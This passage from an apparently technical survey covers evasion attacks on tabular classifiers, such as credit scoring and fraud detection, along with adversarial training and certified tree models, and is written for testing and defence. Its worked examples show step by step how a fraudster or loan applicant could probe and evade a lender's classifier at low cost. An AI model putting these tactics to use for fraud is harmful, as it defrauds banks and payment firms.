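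Most of these results are limited evidence about real attacks because the studies did not enforce all the rules that real data must follow. Of the five studies, only that of Djilani and colleagues enforced relations between features. Li prevented the attack from changing features outside the sender's control but allowed whole numbers to become fractions, so a prompt could list 3.27 packets. When Li rounded such values on one dataset, the success rate fell by 3.6% at a budget of 0.05 and by 22 to 26% at budgets of 0.15 or more. The other three studies let the attack change any feature by any amount within the budget, so their figures include nothing comparable to the 600 feasible rows in the fraud example.

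All five studies also drew the surrogate's training data from the same collection as the target's, so none of them tests an attacker like the loan applicant, who has only another lender's records.

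## Attacks that learn from the classifier's answers

An attacker who can submit rows to the target can change a row, look at the answer and use it to choose the next change. The number of queries he needs depends heavily on whether the target returns a score or only a decision.

### Searching with scores

Suppose the invented bank shows every applicant his score and refuses anyone above 0.40. The man with a score of 0.52 tries three changes separately, each a tenth of a feature's range. Stating 800 euros more income gives 0.43, asking to borrow 4,000 euros less gives 0.45, and stating 2,000 euros less debt gives 0.48. He keeps the first change, adds another 800 euros of income, and the score falls to 0.33. He needed four queries after the original application.

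A greedy search always makes the most promising change. Kireev and colleagues use one in their attack. They represent feasible rows as points in a graph and permitted changes as links, each with a cost, so the attack can weigh a drop in the score against the cost of the change. A greedy search can get stuck when no single change helps, for example because a tree model gives nearby rows the same score or a rule requires two columns to change together. Simonetto and colleagues tested BF*, a graph search from the same line of work that does not handle relations between features. On loan data, BF* left the RLN network with 38.9% robust accuracy, while the evolutionary search MOEVA cut it to 0.8%.

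### MOEVA's three objectives

MOEVA keeps a population of altered rows and tries to lower three numbers for each: the target's probability for the correct class, the distance from the original row, and the total penalty for broken rules. It compares rows by dominance rather than by adding up the three numbers, so the attacker doesn't have to choose how much weight to give each one. One row dominates another if it is at least as good on all three numbers and better on at least one.

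Suppose the applicant wants the loan to pay off his existing debt, so the amount requested must be at least as large as the debt.

| Row | Income | Amount | Debt | Score | Distance | Rule broken by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,400 | 12,000 | 5,000 | 0.52 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 3,200 | 12,000 | 5,000 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0 |
| B | 2,400 | 8,000 | 5,000 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0 |
| C | 2,400 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 1,000 euros |
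| D | 3,200 | 6,000 | 5,000 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0 |

Row A dominates B because it has a lower score at the same distance. A does not dominate C, because C has a lower score even though it breaks the rule, so C can survive into the next generation. In that generation, the search combines values from two parent rows and changes some of them at random. Row D takes its income from A and its amount from C, and a random change then raises the amount from 4,000 to 6,000 euros. D satisfies the rule, gets the loan and dominates C.

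Simonetto and colleagues keep 200 rows as parents after each generation and run MOEVA for 100 generations of 100 new rows, which takes 10,000 queries for each attacked row. A fraudster who made a test payment every minute would need about a week to disguise a single fraud. Few real applications would let an outsider send that many queries, but a bank can easily run the attack on its own model.

A larger search often does not make the attack more effective. When Simonetto and colleagues ran MOEVA for more generations, robust accuracy fell in only 4 of 20 combinations of dataset and network, including RLN and VIME on the botnet data.

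MOEVA works badly without scores. If the bank answers only "approved" or "refused", the original row, A and B are all simply refused. The original has a distance of zero and breaks no rule, so it dominates every other refused row. The search therefore can't favour a row that has moved towards approval.

### Finding the boundary from decisions alone

Label-only attacks avoid this problem by starting on the other side of the decision boundary. They need one row that the target accepts, which may be a real record or one found by random guessing. A fraudster has many such rows, since detectors accept nearly all ordinary payments.

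Suppose the applicant has a colleague who also rents, earns 4,000 euros, has no debts and got a loan of 16,000 euros. Every mixture of the two applications lies on the line

$$x(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,x_{\text{refused}} + \lambda\,x_{\text{accepted}}$$

The decision changes somewhere between $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$. The attacker tests the midpoint and keeps whichever half has a refusal at one end and an approval at the other.

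| Query | λ | Answer | The boundary lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | Refused | 0.500 and 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.750 | Approved | 0.500 and 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.625 | Approved | 0.500 and 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.563 | Approved | 0.500 and 0.563 |
| 5 | 0.531 | Approved | 0.500 and 0.531 |
| 6 | 0.516 | Approved | 0.500 and 0.516 |
| 7 | 0.508 | Approved | 0.500 and 0.508 |

Each query halves the interval that contains the boundary. Six queries narrow it to 1/64 of the line, or 1.6%, and seven narrow it to 1/128, or 0.8%. Locating the boundary to within 1% of the line therefore takes seven queries, however many features the row has.

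The last approved row has an income of about 3,210 euros, debts of 2,460 and a request for 14,030. Its Euclidean distance from the original is 0.170 on the rescaled features, while the shortest change that would get the loan is 0.094 long. The colleague requested more than the applicant did, so part of the change along the line raises the requested amount, which hurts his application.

To find a better direction, attacks such as HopSkipJump make many small random changes to the row at the boundary. If $u_b$ is one of $B$ random directions, $\delta$ a small step and $\phi$ is +1 for an approval and −1 for a refusal, the estimated direction is

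$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x_{\text{boundary}} + \delta u_b)\,u_b$$

Directions that lead to approval count positively and the others negatively, so the average points roughly straight away from the boundary on the approved side. The attacker moves the row that way, searches the line from there back to the original, and repeats both steps. With normally distributed directions and a flat boundary in $d$ dimensions, the cosine between the estimate and the true direction is about

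$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \pi(d-1)/(2B)}}$$

With a hundred test rows, the cosine between the estimated and true directions is 0.98 for 3 features but only 0.63 for 100. Finding the direction therefore takes many more test rows than finding the boundary, and the classifier refuses about half of them.

The attack starts with an adversarial row and uses its queries to move that row closer to the original. A tester who sets no distance limit will therefore record a success whenever the attack finds a feasible starting row. The loan applicant may not care about the distance either, and he has no reason to continue if his first altered form gets the loan.

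### Categorical features

The line search assumes that a mixture of two rows is also a valid row. Suppose the colleague owns her home. Halfway along the line, housing would be 0.5. The attack has to round it, so the applicant switches from renting to owning there, and his score drops from just above 0.40 to 0.31. The line search correctly finds the boundary at this switch, but the approved row is now well inside the approved region. It stays approved after every small change to its numbers, so the formula for the direction averages random vectors that it has all given the same sign.

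One remedy is to treat the categories separately. The attacker sets each category back to its original value, checks with one query that the row still gets approval, and runs the line search only on the numbers.

Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary on the Table*, combine both kinds of feature in one label-only attack. It ranks features by SHAP value, a measure of how much each feature contributes to a prediction, and then has three stages:

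1. It makes random changes, mostly to the most important features, and widens them until the decision changes.
2. It repeatedly halves the gap between the last row with the old decision and the first with the new one.
3. It moves one feature at a time back towards its original value and keeps each move only if the decision is still wrong.

For categorical features, the attack sorts the possible values by the size of their SHAP values and usually moves to one with a SHAP value of similar size. After every move, it picks the nearest valid category, so it never submits a value that falls between categories.

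The attack uses only the size of each contribution and ignores its sign. If half of a bank's customers rent, the weight of 0.4 gives renting a contribution of +0.2 and owning −0.2, relative to the average customer. The attack treats the two as close together because they have the same size, even though they push the decision in opposite directions. This may help it find a row that gets past the classifier, but it makes the reported distance a poor measure of how much the row has changed.

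Kazoom and colleagues attacked eight models, including XGBoost, a random forest and the foundation model TabPFN, on five public datasets. Success rates ranged from 95.4 to 100%. On credit card approvals, the attacks succeeded 95.7 to 97.6% of the time against seven of the models and every time against the eighth, a language model without fine-tuning that had classified only 53% of the unaltered rows correctly.

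Some of the other successes are also doubtful as adversarial examples. One dataset records the weights on the two sides of a scale and their distances from the centre, and the model predicts which way the scale tips. Changing a weight can change the correct answer, so a changed prediction is not necessarily an error.

Kazoom and colleagues call their attack query-efficient but report iterations rather than queries. The average number of iterations ranges from 3.3 to the maximum of 10, and each iteration can take several queries. They calculate that the third stage needs at most $K \cdot d$ queries, where $d$ is the number of features and $K$ is the most updates to any one feature. With 20 features and 10 updates, the limit is 200 queries. This limit doesn't include estimating the SHAP values, which an attacker with label-only access would have to do using further queries or a surrogate.

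### How few queries can suffice

Lowd and Meek studied in *Adversarial Learning* (2005) how many queries an attacker needs to find an accepted row with close to the smallest possible change, where changes to some features may count more than others. For a linear classifier with continuous features, if each change counts in proportion to its size, the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features and with the logarithm of the accuracy the attacker wants. For features that are all zero or one and count equally, they gave a method that changes at most twice as many features as necessary.

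The continuous case takes few queries because both the score and the cost are sums over the features. Ignoring the limits on each feature's range, the attacker can always achieve the lowest cost by changing only one feature, the one that lowers the score most per euro. The attacker can find this change by searching along one feature at a time.

The loan applicant first tries the most favourable value for each of his three features, one at a time. Stating no debts gives him a score of 0.401, which is still a refusal, so changing his debts alone is not enough. Changing either of the other two features can get him approved, and he finds with seven more queries on each that he needs about 1,010 euros more income or a request about 6,740 euros smaller. He has used 17 queries, or 17 months of applications. With 100 features, the same method would take about 800 queries, compared with 10,000 for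 MOEVA.

The searches also show that income has more influence on the decision than the amount does. The required changes are 0.126 of the range for income and 0.168 for the amount, a ratio of three to four, so the weights must be in a ratio of four to three. The attacker has learned this part of the bank's model, to within a small error, from seven queries per feature.

The guarantee does not extend to tree ensembles in general. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that even an attacker who can read every split faces an NP-complete problem, and an attacker who sees only the classifier's decisions has less information. Practical label-only attacks on trees therefore have to rely on search methods that often work but may miss a small change that would fool the classifier.

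### When a refusal costs more than an approval

Query counts should distinguish refused queries from accepted ones. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr argue in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) that most security classifiers exist to keep bad inputs out, so a refused query can lead to a suspended account or extra checks, while an accepted one attracts no attention. They found that existing label-only attacks trigger many refusals. Their redesigned attacks on image classifiers triggered 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer, but often needed many more queries overall.

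For example, suppose a fraudster uses the line search to locate the boundary to within 1% of the line's length. A refused payment costs him 50 euros because he has to buy another stolen card, and an accepted test payment costs him 1 euro.

| Search | Most queries | Most refusals | Highest cost in euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the interval each time | 7 | 7 | 350 |
| Take shrinking steps from the accepted end, then steps of 1% | 14 | 2 | 112 |
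| Take steps of 1% from the accepted end | 99 | 1 | 148 |

In the second search, the steps shrink from 14% to 13%, 12% and so on until a payment fails. The fraudster then returns to the last accepted row and moves on in steps of 1%. This search uses twice as many queries as halving but costs him less than a third as much in the worst case.

MOEVA scores poorly on this measure because it starts from a refused row and may have to submit many more before it finds one that passes. The applicant's situation is different again, because an approval gives him what he wanted. He would continue only to get a larger loan or make a cheaper change.

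### Query attacks and surrogate attacks compared

In *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024) ran both kinds of attack on the same four models: XGBoost, LightGBM, another gradient-boosting model and a random forest. The three datasets cover Twitter users (some of whom post hateful content), intensive-care patients and the quality of video streams. An expert decided which features an attacker could change.

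The query attacks were HopSkipJump and the older boundary attack, which makes random moves along the decision boundary and keeps those that bring the row closer to the original. Both need only the class that the target predicts. The surrogate attacks used a neural network trained on separate data and submitted one row to the target. One version changed features picked at random, and four changed features that were important in a tree model the attacker had trained. The table gives the range of success rates, in percent, across the four targets.

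| Data (mutable features) | Boundary attack | HopSkipJump | Surrogate, random features | Surrogate, important features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter (109 of 115) | 100 | 100 | 2.7–13.7 | 20.3–85.7 |
| Intensive care (45 of 74) | 98.6–99.9 | 97.9–99.2 | 8.2–21.4 | 16.1–48.9 |
| Video (9 of 23) | 65.9–82.6 | 50.0–67.9 | 49.8–50.1 | 49.5–50.6 |

The near-perfect success rates are due in large part to having no limit on the distance between the original and altered rows. On the Twitter data, the query attacks changed around 103 features per row, while the surrogate attacks changed about 7. On the video data, where the attacker could change only nine features, the query attacks often failed.

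Many of the video results are less than one percentage point from 50%. The test set had equal numbers of rows from each class, so the attacks may have flipped nearly every row of one class and almost none of the other. If so, an attacker who wanted one particular error would succeed nearly always or hardly ever, depending on the error. Itzhakev and colleagues do not give success rates by class.

The average number of queries varied enormously.

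| Data | Boundary attack | HopSkipJump | Surrogate attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 275–310 | About 120,000 | 1 |
| Intensive care | 902–3,532 | 119,000–122,000 | 1 |
| Video | 57,600–60,200 | 16,300–118,400 | 1 |

HopSkipJump's query counts for the first two datasets mostly reflect its settings. It ran for 50 rounds, starting with 500 test rows in the first round, and the standard method increases the number of test rows in proportion to the square root of the round number. That adds up to about 119,500 queries, almost exactly what Itzhakev and colleagues report. The attack kept refining rows that already fooled the target, so this total does not measure how many queries it needed to succeed.

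The results for the surrogate attacks may be slightly inflated. Itzhakev and colleagues duplicated rows of the rare class to balance the classes before dividing the data between target and surrogate. Copies of the same record could therefore end up in both parts, although the attacker was assumed to have none of the target's training data.

Choosing the right features mattered more than matching the target's model type. Against LightGBM on the Twitter data, the attack succeeded on 45.1% of rows when it ranked features with another LightGBM model and on 84.1% when it ranked them with a random forest. The random forest's ranking worked best against all four targets on that dataset.

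Itzhakev and colleagues judged the quality of the successful rows partly by whether an anomaly detector flagged them. They used an isolation forest, which flags rows that are easy to separate from the rest. It flagged every row from the boundary attack on the Twitter data and 95 to 97% on the intensive-care data, but fewer than 30% of the rows from surrogate attacks on important features. It also flagged only 20 to 30% of HopSkipJump's rows on the intensive-care data, so query attacks don't always produce unusual rows. The boundary attack may produce them because it starts from random values, and starting from a real accepted record might make its rows less unusual.

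To keep related medical features consistent, both kinds of attack used regression models to predict four of the columns from the others. This suits an attacker who knows that a column depends on others but doesn't know how. The predictions are only approximate, so they would still break an exact rule such as the instalment formula.

Surrogate attacks also take less time per row when the attacker has many rows to alter. Itzhakev and colleagues report that query attacks took an average of 518 seconds per row. Training the surrogate and the model that ranked the features took 240 seconds, but crafting each row afterwards took less than a tenth of a second. A fraudster with hundreds of payments to disguise only has to train these models once, whereas a query attack starts again with each row.

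### Starting from the surrogate's example

An attacker with a surrogate and a few queries can use the surrogate to choose the direction in which to change a row, and the target's answers to decide how far to go. If the target rejects the changed row, the attacker moves further in the same direction. If the target accepts it, the attacker searches the line back to the original row for a smaller change that the target still accepts.

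Suppose the applicant's surrogate gives equal weight to income, amount and debt, although the bank's weights are 4, 3 and 2. Using the surrogate, he changes all three equally, submits a row at a distance of 0.20, and gets an approval. Seven more queries find the boundary at a distance of 0.097, only 4% further than the shortest possible change. Searching along the line to his colleague's approved application took one fewer query in total, but reached the boundary at 0.170.

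Suya, Chi and colleagues found in *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2020) that starting from a surrogate's examples usually saved queries when attacking image classifiers. There is less evidence for tabular classifiers. CAA restores the original row before it runs MOEVA, so it doesn't reuse CAPGD's failed attempts. A tester could instead add those attempts to MOEVA's starting population. MOEVA would penalize them for their distance from the original row and for the rules they break, but those with lower scores would survive and pass on useful values.

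A bad surrogate can also mislead the search. If the target penalises a gap between stated and visible income, for example, moving further in the surrogate's direction may raise the target's score. The attacker should then try another surrogate or a real accepted row, and can retrain the surrogate on the answers already collected.

### Choosing attacks for a test

The choice of attacks depends on which answers the target exposes and how many an attacker can collect. The surrogate attacks in the table's first line belong in every test because they need only one query per row of data. Each later line lists attacks to add to them.

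| Answers available | Attacks to include |
|---|---|
| None before the final attempt | Surrogates of several designs, with random changes of the same size for comparison |
| A few decisions | A line search from the surrogate's row and from a real accepted row; searches along single features |
| Thousands of decisions | A boundary attack that handles categories separately, started from both kinds of row |
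| A few scores | A greedy search over single changes, started from the original and from the surrogate's row |
| Thousands of scores | MOEVA, and the label-only attacks as a check |

The last line includes label-only attacks because an attacker who sees scores can ignore them, and scores that barely change can mislead a search. For the same reason, a tester should not assume that hiding the scores makes a model safe without first running the attacks in the third line.

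All these attacks need the same limit on the size or cost of a change. Otherwise, the boundary attacks will score best by rewriting the row. The tester should record the best feasible row after 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries, and the number of refusals so far. A bank that allows one application a month can then look at the result for 10 queries, and a payment company can work out how many cards a fraudster would lose before reaching 1,000 queries.

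## Training a classifier that is harder to evade

A bank can also change the model itself, so that the changes an applicant is able to make have less effect on his score. The usual method is adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked rows that keep their correct labels. It looks for the parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{x' \in F(x_i)} L(\theta, x', y_i)$$

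Here $F(x_i)$ is the set of feasible rows that an attacker could reach from row $x_i$ within his budget, $y_i$ is the correct label and $L$ is the loss. For any given model, the inner maximum picks the most damaging of those rows. The outer minimum picks the model with the lowest average loss on these worst rows. A training program approximates this by repeating four steps:

1. Take a batch of training rows.
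2. Attack them, using the model's current parameters.
3. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked rows, often mixed with unaltered ones.
4. Go back to the first step and attack again, because the old changes were aimed at a model that no longer exists.

For the invented bank's logistic regression, the inner maximum can be calculated directly. If the applicant can change each of his three numeric features by up to 0.06, he can lower the sum *z* by at most 0.06 × (4 + 3 + 2) = 0.54. This reduction is proportional to the sum of the weights, so adversarial training favours smaller weights on the features an attacker can change. The table compares the bank's model with one that halves those three weights and keeps everything else the same, including the threshold of 0.40.

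| Application | Original weights | Halved weights |
|---|---|---|
| The bad borrower's honest form | 0.52, refused | 0.50, refused |
| The same man's worst form within the limit | 0.39, approved | 0.43, refused |
| A good borrower who earns 3,400 euros, asks for 12,000, owes 4,000 and rents | 0.38, approved | 0.43, refused |

The second model resists the attack, but it relies less on income and debt, so it denies an honest customer a loan she would otherwise have received.

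### Results on benchmarks

In early results, adversarial training helped some architectures much more than others. In a 2023 preprint by Simonetto and colleagues, it raised the robust accuracy of RLN on Lending Club loans from 0.1% to 66.1%, but that of VIME only from 6.6% to 14.7%. *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) extended the comparison to five architectures and five datasets. The table gives its results, in percent, before and after adversarial training, against an attacker who ran CAA with full access to the model.

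| Data | Rows | RLN | TabTransformer | VIME | TabNet | STG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Unaltered | 68.3 → 69.5 | 69.5 → 73.9 | 67.0 → 65.5 | 67.4 → 0.0 | 66.4 → 15.6 |
| Loans | Attacked | 0.0 → 63.0 | 7.9 → 70.3 | 2.4 → 10.4 | 0.4 → 0.0 | 53.6 → 12.1 |
| Phishing | Unaltered | 94.4 → 95.2 | 93.6 → 93.9 | 92.5 → 93.4 | 93.4 → 99.5 | 93.3 → 94.3 |
| Phishing | Attacked | 10.8 → 56.2 | 8.9 → 56.7 | 49.5 → 69.8 | 11.0 → 91.8 | 58.0 → 90.0 |
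| Intensive care | Unaltered | 77.5 → 78.0 | 75.5 → 77.3 | 72.3 → 72.1 | 79.8 → 98.4 | 77.7 → 62.6 |
| Intensive care | Attacked | 60.9 → 66.6 | 45.9 → 65.1 | 50.3 → 52.1 | 5.3 → 58.4 | 50.3 → 45.2 |
| Botnets | Unaltered | 97.8 → 97.3 | 95.3 → 95.3 | 95.1 → 95.1 | 96.0 → 0.2 | 95.3 → 95.1 |
| Botnets | Attacked | 94.1 → 97.1 | 95.3 → 95.3 | 40.8 → 94.0 | 0.0 → 0.2 | 95.3 → 95.1 |

On the fifth dataset, which concerns malware, every model withstood the attack even with ordinary training.

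The 2024 loan results agree with the earlier ones, with large gains for RLN and TabTransformer and a small one for VIME. But after adversarial training, even without an attack, STG recognised only 15.6% of bad loans and TabNet recognised none. A lender who looked only at RLN and TabTransformer would miss this risk.

These figures don't include false alarms on clean data. About 80% of the loans in the dataset were repaid, so a model that approved everyone would be right about 80% of the time. TabNet's 0.0% must therefore be the share of bad loans it caught, and the table doesn't show how many good borrowers each model refused. Some of the improvements are hard to judge for the same reason. TabNet's results on phishing rose to 99.5% without an attack and 91.8% with one, but a model that flagged nearly every web address would score about as well. A tester should always report a hardened model's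 false alarms alongside its robust accuracy.

Djilani and colleagues later attacked the hardened networks from this benchmark again. They found the same 63.0% for RLN on loans and a slightly lower figure on phishing addresses (52.3% instead of 56.2%). Because they reused the trained models and included some of the same researchers, this confirms only that the attack gives stable results, not that repeating the adversarial training would.

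Adding synthetic training data sometimes helped. Simonetto and colleagues produced synthetic rows for the benchmark with several generators and with Cutmix, which replaces half of a row's features with those of another row of the same class. Cutmix ignores relations between features, so it could combine one loan's amount with another's instalment. After adversarial training, it still gave the best robust accuracy in 7 of 20 combinations of dataset and architecture, compared with 4 for training without synthetic rows. On phishing addresses, ordinary training with some kinds of synthetic data beat adversarial training without any. No method was best for every task, so a bank has to compare them on its own data.

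### When an attack reveals the correct label

Some hardened models in a credit study did better on attacked rows than on unaltered ones, which is suspicious. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, trained a logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer on a Lending Club extract of nearly 400,000 loans. Attacked rows made up 20% of the adversarial training data. The gradient attacks could change features such as income, debt-to-income ratio and credit card balances, each by up to 0.1 of its range. The table shows the results for PGD, in percent.

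| Model and training | Defaults caught, unaltered | Defaults caught, attacked | Paid loans approved, unaltered | Paid loans approved, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, ordinary | 75.8 | 65.0 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
| Logistic regression, PGD | 74.5 | 89.9 | 83.5 | 83.5 |
| Neural network, ordinary | 77.3 | 69.7 | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| Neural network, PGD | 71.3 | 88.8 | 86.5 | 86.5 |
| Transformer, ordinary | 75.9 | 65.6 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
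| Transformer, PGD | 73.9 | 94.3 | 84.9 | 84.9 |

The last two columns are identical in every line, so the attack almost certainly altered only the defaults. This fits the attack's purpose, since only bad borrowers need to evade the classifier. But it also means that the alteration identifies a row as a default in both the training and test data, so a model can score well by learning to detect the alteration. Niewzwaag and colleagues acknowledge that the attack adds a shift which the model "learns to recognise", and say this is why the scores improve.

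The logistic regression allows a stricter check. Its gradient has the same signs for every row, so the attack adds the same shift to every default, except where values reach the end of their range. If the attack had used the hardened model's weights, the shift could only have lowered each default's risk score, and the model could not have caught more than the 74.5% it caught without an attack. It caught 89.9%, so the attack must have used a different model's weights, probably those of the model with ordinary training.

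For the logistic regression, then, the 89.9% is at best a surrogate-only result, for an attacker who does not know that the bank has retrained its model. In a linear model, if a shift raises the score, the opposite shift lowers it by the same amount. An attacker who knew about the retraining could therefore reverse the changes that worked on the old model, for instance by stating a lower income instead of a higher one.

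The study's salt-and-pepper noise attack sets random features to their highest or lowest values in both good and bad loans, so it leaves no such mark. Training on it helped far less, raising the transformer's AUC on noisy rows from 0.864 to 0.879, while training on PGD raised its AUC on PGD rows from 0.868 to 0.976. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two attacks also differ in other ways. Two direct tests would settle the question. One is to recompute the PGD attack on each trained model, and the other is to make the same PGD changes to good loans and check whether the model starts classifying them as bad.

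Training the transformer on rows altered by DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary, gave more believable results. It raised the share of defaults caught on DeepFool rows from 50.5% to 70.7%, just below the 72.2% that the hardened model caught without an attack. Niewzwaag and colleagues attribute this to a real hardening of the boundary, but that conclusion also depends on which model supplied the attacked rows.

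They report little loss on clean data, and some models' overall accuracy improved. The transformer trained on FGSM rose from 82.4% to 84.6%, but the share of defaults it caught fell from 75.9% to 68.4%. Most of that fall comes from the model refusing fewer applicants, since its AUC hardly moved (0.905 to 0.901), and a lender could undo much of it by adjusting the threshold. Djilani and colleagues' foundation models reach an AUC of only about 0.71 on Lending Club data, and a gap this large may mean that a column in the newer study's extract reveals the outcome.

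### Passing changes through feature engineering

Fraud detectors also use totals and averages that the payment company calculates. If adversarial training alters those columns directly, it may create combinations that no series of payments could produce. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) describes a method developed at the fraud-detection company Feedzai that alters only the raw payment and then updates the calculated columns to match.

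Some totals can be updated exactly when an attack changes a payment. If a card has spent 1,200 dollars in the past hour, including a payment of 100, and the attack lowers that payment to 50, the total becomes 1,150. Changing a payment's time makes the update harder, because it also changes which other payments fall within the hour, and recalculating this for every attempted attack would take too long. Melo and colleagues use two approximations. For a total of many payments, such as a large shop's monthly sales, they look up its average value at the new time. For a total of few payments, they train a regression model to predict the new value. They dropped the columns that these models predicted badly, and the fraud detector performed about as well without them.

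They also assigned each change a cost, based on interviews with fraud experts, on a scale where making every change in full totals 100.

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network details | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time, by up to a week | up to 18 |
| Amount | up to 26 |
| New card number, other card details kept | 33 |
| Completely different card | 49 |

The target was a gradient-boosted tree model that used about 250 engineered features and was trained on online card payments from a payment network. The attack was a greedy search guided by the model's scores. Each round of adversarial training attacked 5% of the frauds and added trees to correct the resulting errors. The rounds continued until performance on attacked validation data stopped improving.

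Melo and colleagues measured performance by the area under the part of the ROC curve where the model flags at most 1% of genuine payments. The undefended model lost about 30% of its performance under moderate attacks and did no better than guessing under the most aggressive ones. Adversarial training prevented most of this loss, but it reduced performance on unattacked payments by 4 to 7%, with the largest reduction in models trained against the most aggressive attacks. A model trained with a budget of 30, which is too small for a change of card, resisted small attacks better than models trained with larger budgets. A company that considers card changes unlikely might therefore prefer the smaller budget.

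Melo and colleagues reran the attack on each hardened model and state that it never made a fraud easier to detect, so their results avoid the problem in the credit study. They assume an attacker with score access, who is stronger than one with only a surrogate. But they tested with the same kind of search and the same estimates of the calculated columns as in training, so a different search might do better. They didn't test a surrogate attack.

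### Training against an attacker who counts costs

Kireev and colleagues train neural networks against the attackers they define by cost and profit. Their attack takes thousands of queries for each row, too many to repeat throughout training, so they replace it with PGD on a simplified problem. PGD needs continuous features, so the simplified attack can move part of the way from one category to another for a proportional part of the cost. If the cheapest new card type costs 20 dollars, a move halfway there costs 10, though a real fraudster with 10 dollars could not change his card type at all. The simplified attacker can make every change the real one can at the same price or less, so the training covers every real attack but is harder than it needs to be.

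One training method for defending against an attacker who wants a profit gives each row its own budget, which is the most the attacker could spend on changing that row and still make an acceptable profit. Training then concentrates the model's protection on the rows that would be most profitable to attack.

Training with a fixed budget and training on profit both worked when the defender had guessed the attacker's aims and budget correctly. On online payments, an attacker facing a model trained with a fixed budget had to spend more than that budget to succeed. But a model trained for a budget of $10 gave little protection against an attacker with $1,000. On home loans, training with a fixed budget hardly helped against an attacker who sought profit, and in one setting it increased the attacker's earnings. Training on profit helped against both kinds of attacker. On home loans, even its loosest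 setting, which ignored attacks that earned less than a million dollars, cut the success of attacks by 40% with no loss of accuracy.

These results are again for an attacker who sees the hardened model's scores, and attacks using a surrogate were not tested separately. The amount of accuracy lost on clean data depended on the attacker's budget assumed in training. On online payments, training against a budget of 30 dollars lowered accuracy so much that the company would have done better to drop the features a fraudster could change.

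The simplified attack also suggests that attacks used in training need not obey the rules of the data. It can produce impossible rows, such as a payment made partly from one type of card and partly from another, yet the hardened models resisted the real attack, which submits only valid rows. The mathematics supports this result, because a model with a low loss on every row in a large set also has a low loss on the feasible rows within that set.

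Training on rows that break the data's rules has two drawbacks. The model loses accuracy in order to resist rows that will never arrive. The training attack also finds only one bad row at a time, so it may keep finding impossible rows while the model stays weak against possible ones. Relations such as the instalment formula make this more likely, because nearly every change that ignores them breaks them. Kireev and colleagues left such features out of their experiments.

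The final test must in any case use attacks that obey the rules. In the *Tabular Bench* experiments, Simonetto and colleagues found that an ordinary model's resistance to attacks that ignore the rules was unrelated to its resistance to attacks that obey them. After adversarial training with synthetic data, the two were related for only three of the five architectures.

### Trees that choose splits for the worst case

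A decision tree has no useful gradient, so PGD cannot generate attacks to train it on. The Feedzai method finds attacks by search instead, but a bank can also change how the tree is trained. An ordinary training algorithm tries many possible splits and keeps the one that separates the classes best. A robust algorithm scores each split as if an attacker had moved rows across it wherever he could do so and would benefit, then keeps the split with the best score.

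Suppose a lender has records of 100 good and 100 bad borrowers, and bad borrowers can overstate their income by up to 400 euros. The table compares three rules for refusing a loan.

| Refuse if | Errors on honest forms | Errors in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Stated income is below 2,500 euros | 20 | 60 |
| Stated income is below 2,900 euros | 34 | 40 |
| The credit bureau has a record of missed payments | 35 | 35 |

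The first rule wrongly refuses 10 good borrowers and approves 10 bad ones. But another 40 bad borrowers earn between 2,100 and 2,500 euros, and all of them can lie their way past it. Raising the limit to 2,900 euros leaves only six bad borrowers within reach, at the price of refusing 30 good ones. The third rule uses a feature that borrowers cannot change, so its two error counts are equal. An ordinary learner chooses the first rule and a robust learner the third. If nobody lies, that choice lowers accuracy from 90% to 82.5%. (Real learners usually compare a smoother measure than the number of errors, but the principle is the same.)

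Trees also make it possible to certify a decision, which means proving that no change to the input within a given limit can alter it. In the two-tree ensemble from the first loan example, one tree splits on income at 2,500 euros and the other on the requested amount at 10,000 euros. The bank refuses anyone whose tree outputs sum to more than about −0.41, which corresponds to a score of 0.40.

A new applicant earns 1,600 euros and asks for 16,000, which gives him a sum of 0.2. He would have to overstate his income by 900 euros, or 0.1125 of its range, to reach the split on income. Asking for less than 10,000 euros would lower his sum only to −0.2, and he would still be refused. His refusal is therefore certified against any change of less than 0.1125 per feature. The man in the original example earns 2,400 euros and needs only 100 more to get his loan, so his refusal is certified only against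 changes of less than 0.0125.

With larger trees, the bank can find the lowest leaf value the applicant could reach in each tree and add these values up. If the total is still above the threshold, the refusal is certain. If it isn't, the bank can't yet tell whether the applicant could avoid refusal, because two trees may need contradictory changes, such as an income both above and below 2,500 euros. Computing an exact answer for a whole ensemble can take a very long time because the problem is NP-complete.

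Setting a separate limit for each feature makes the task easier. According to Kireev and colleagues' review of earlier work, Andriushchenko and Hein use such limits to split a problem with many features into single-feature problems. Kireev and colleagues object that separate limits cannot represent an attack's total cost. A fraudster with 30 dollars may be able to afford either of two changes but not both, yet under separate limits a robust tree has to withstand both at once. The certificate remains valid for him but may be too cautious, and the tree may give up more accuracy than necessary.

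A certificate covers both full-knowledge and surrogate attackers, because it rules out every successful change within a set limit. Certificates give a lower bound on the share of decisions that withstand all such changes, and attacks give an upper bound. If 70% of a bank's refusals are certified and an attack within the same limit overturns 20%, the true share is between 70% and 80%. Certificates don't cover changes beyond the limit, so if the bank assumes that applicants overstate their income by at most 400 euros, its certificates don't apply to an applicant who adds 1,000 euros.

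### Leaving out what an attacker can change

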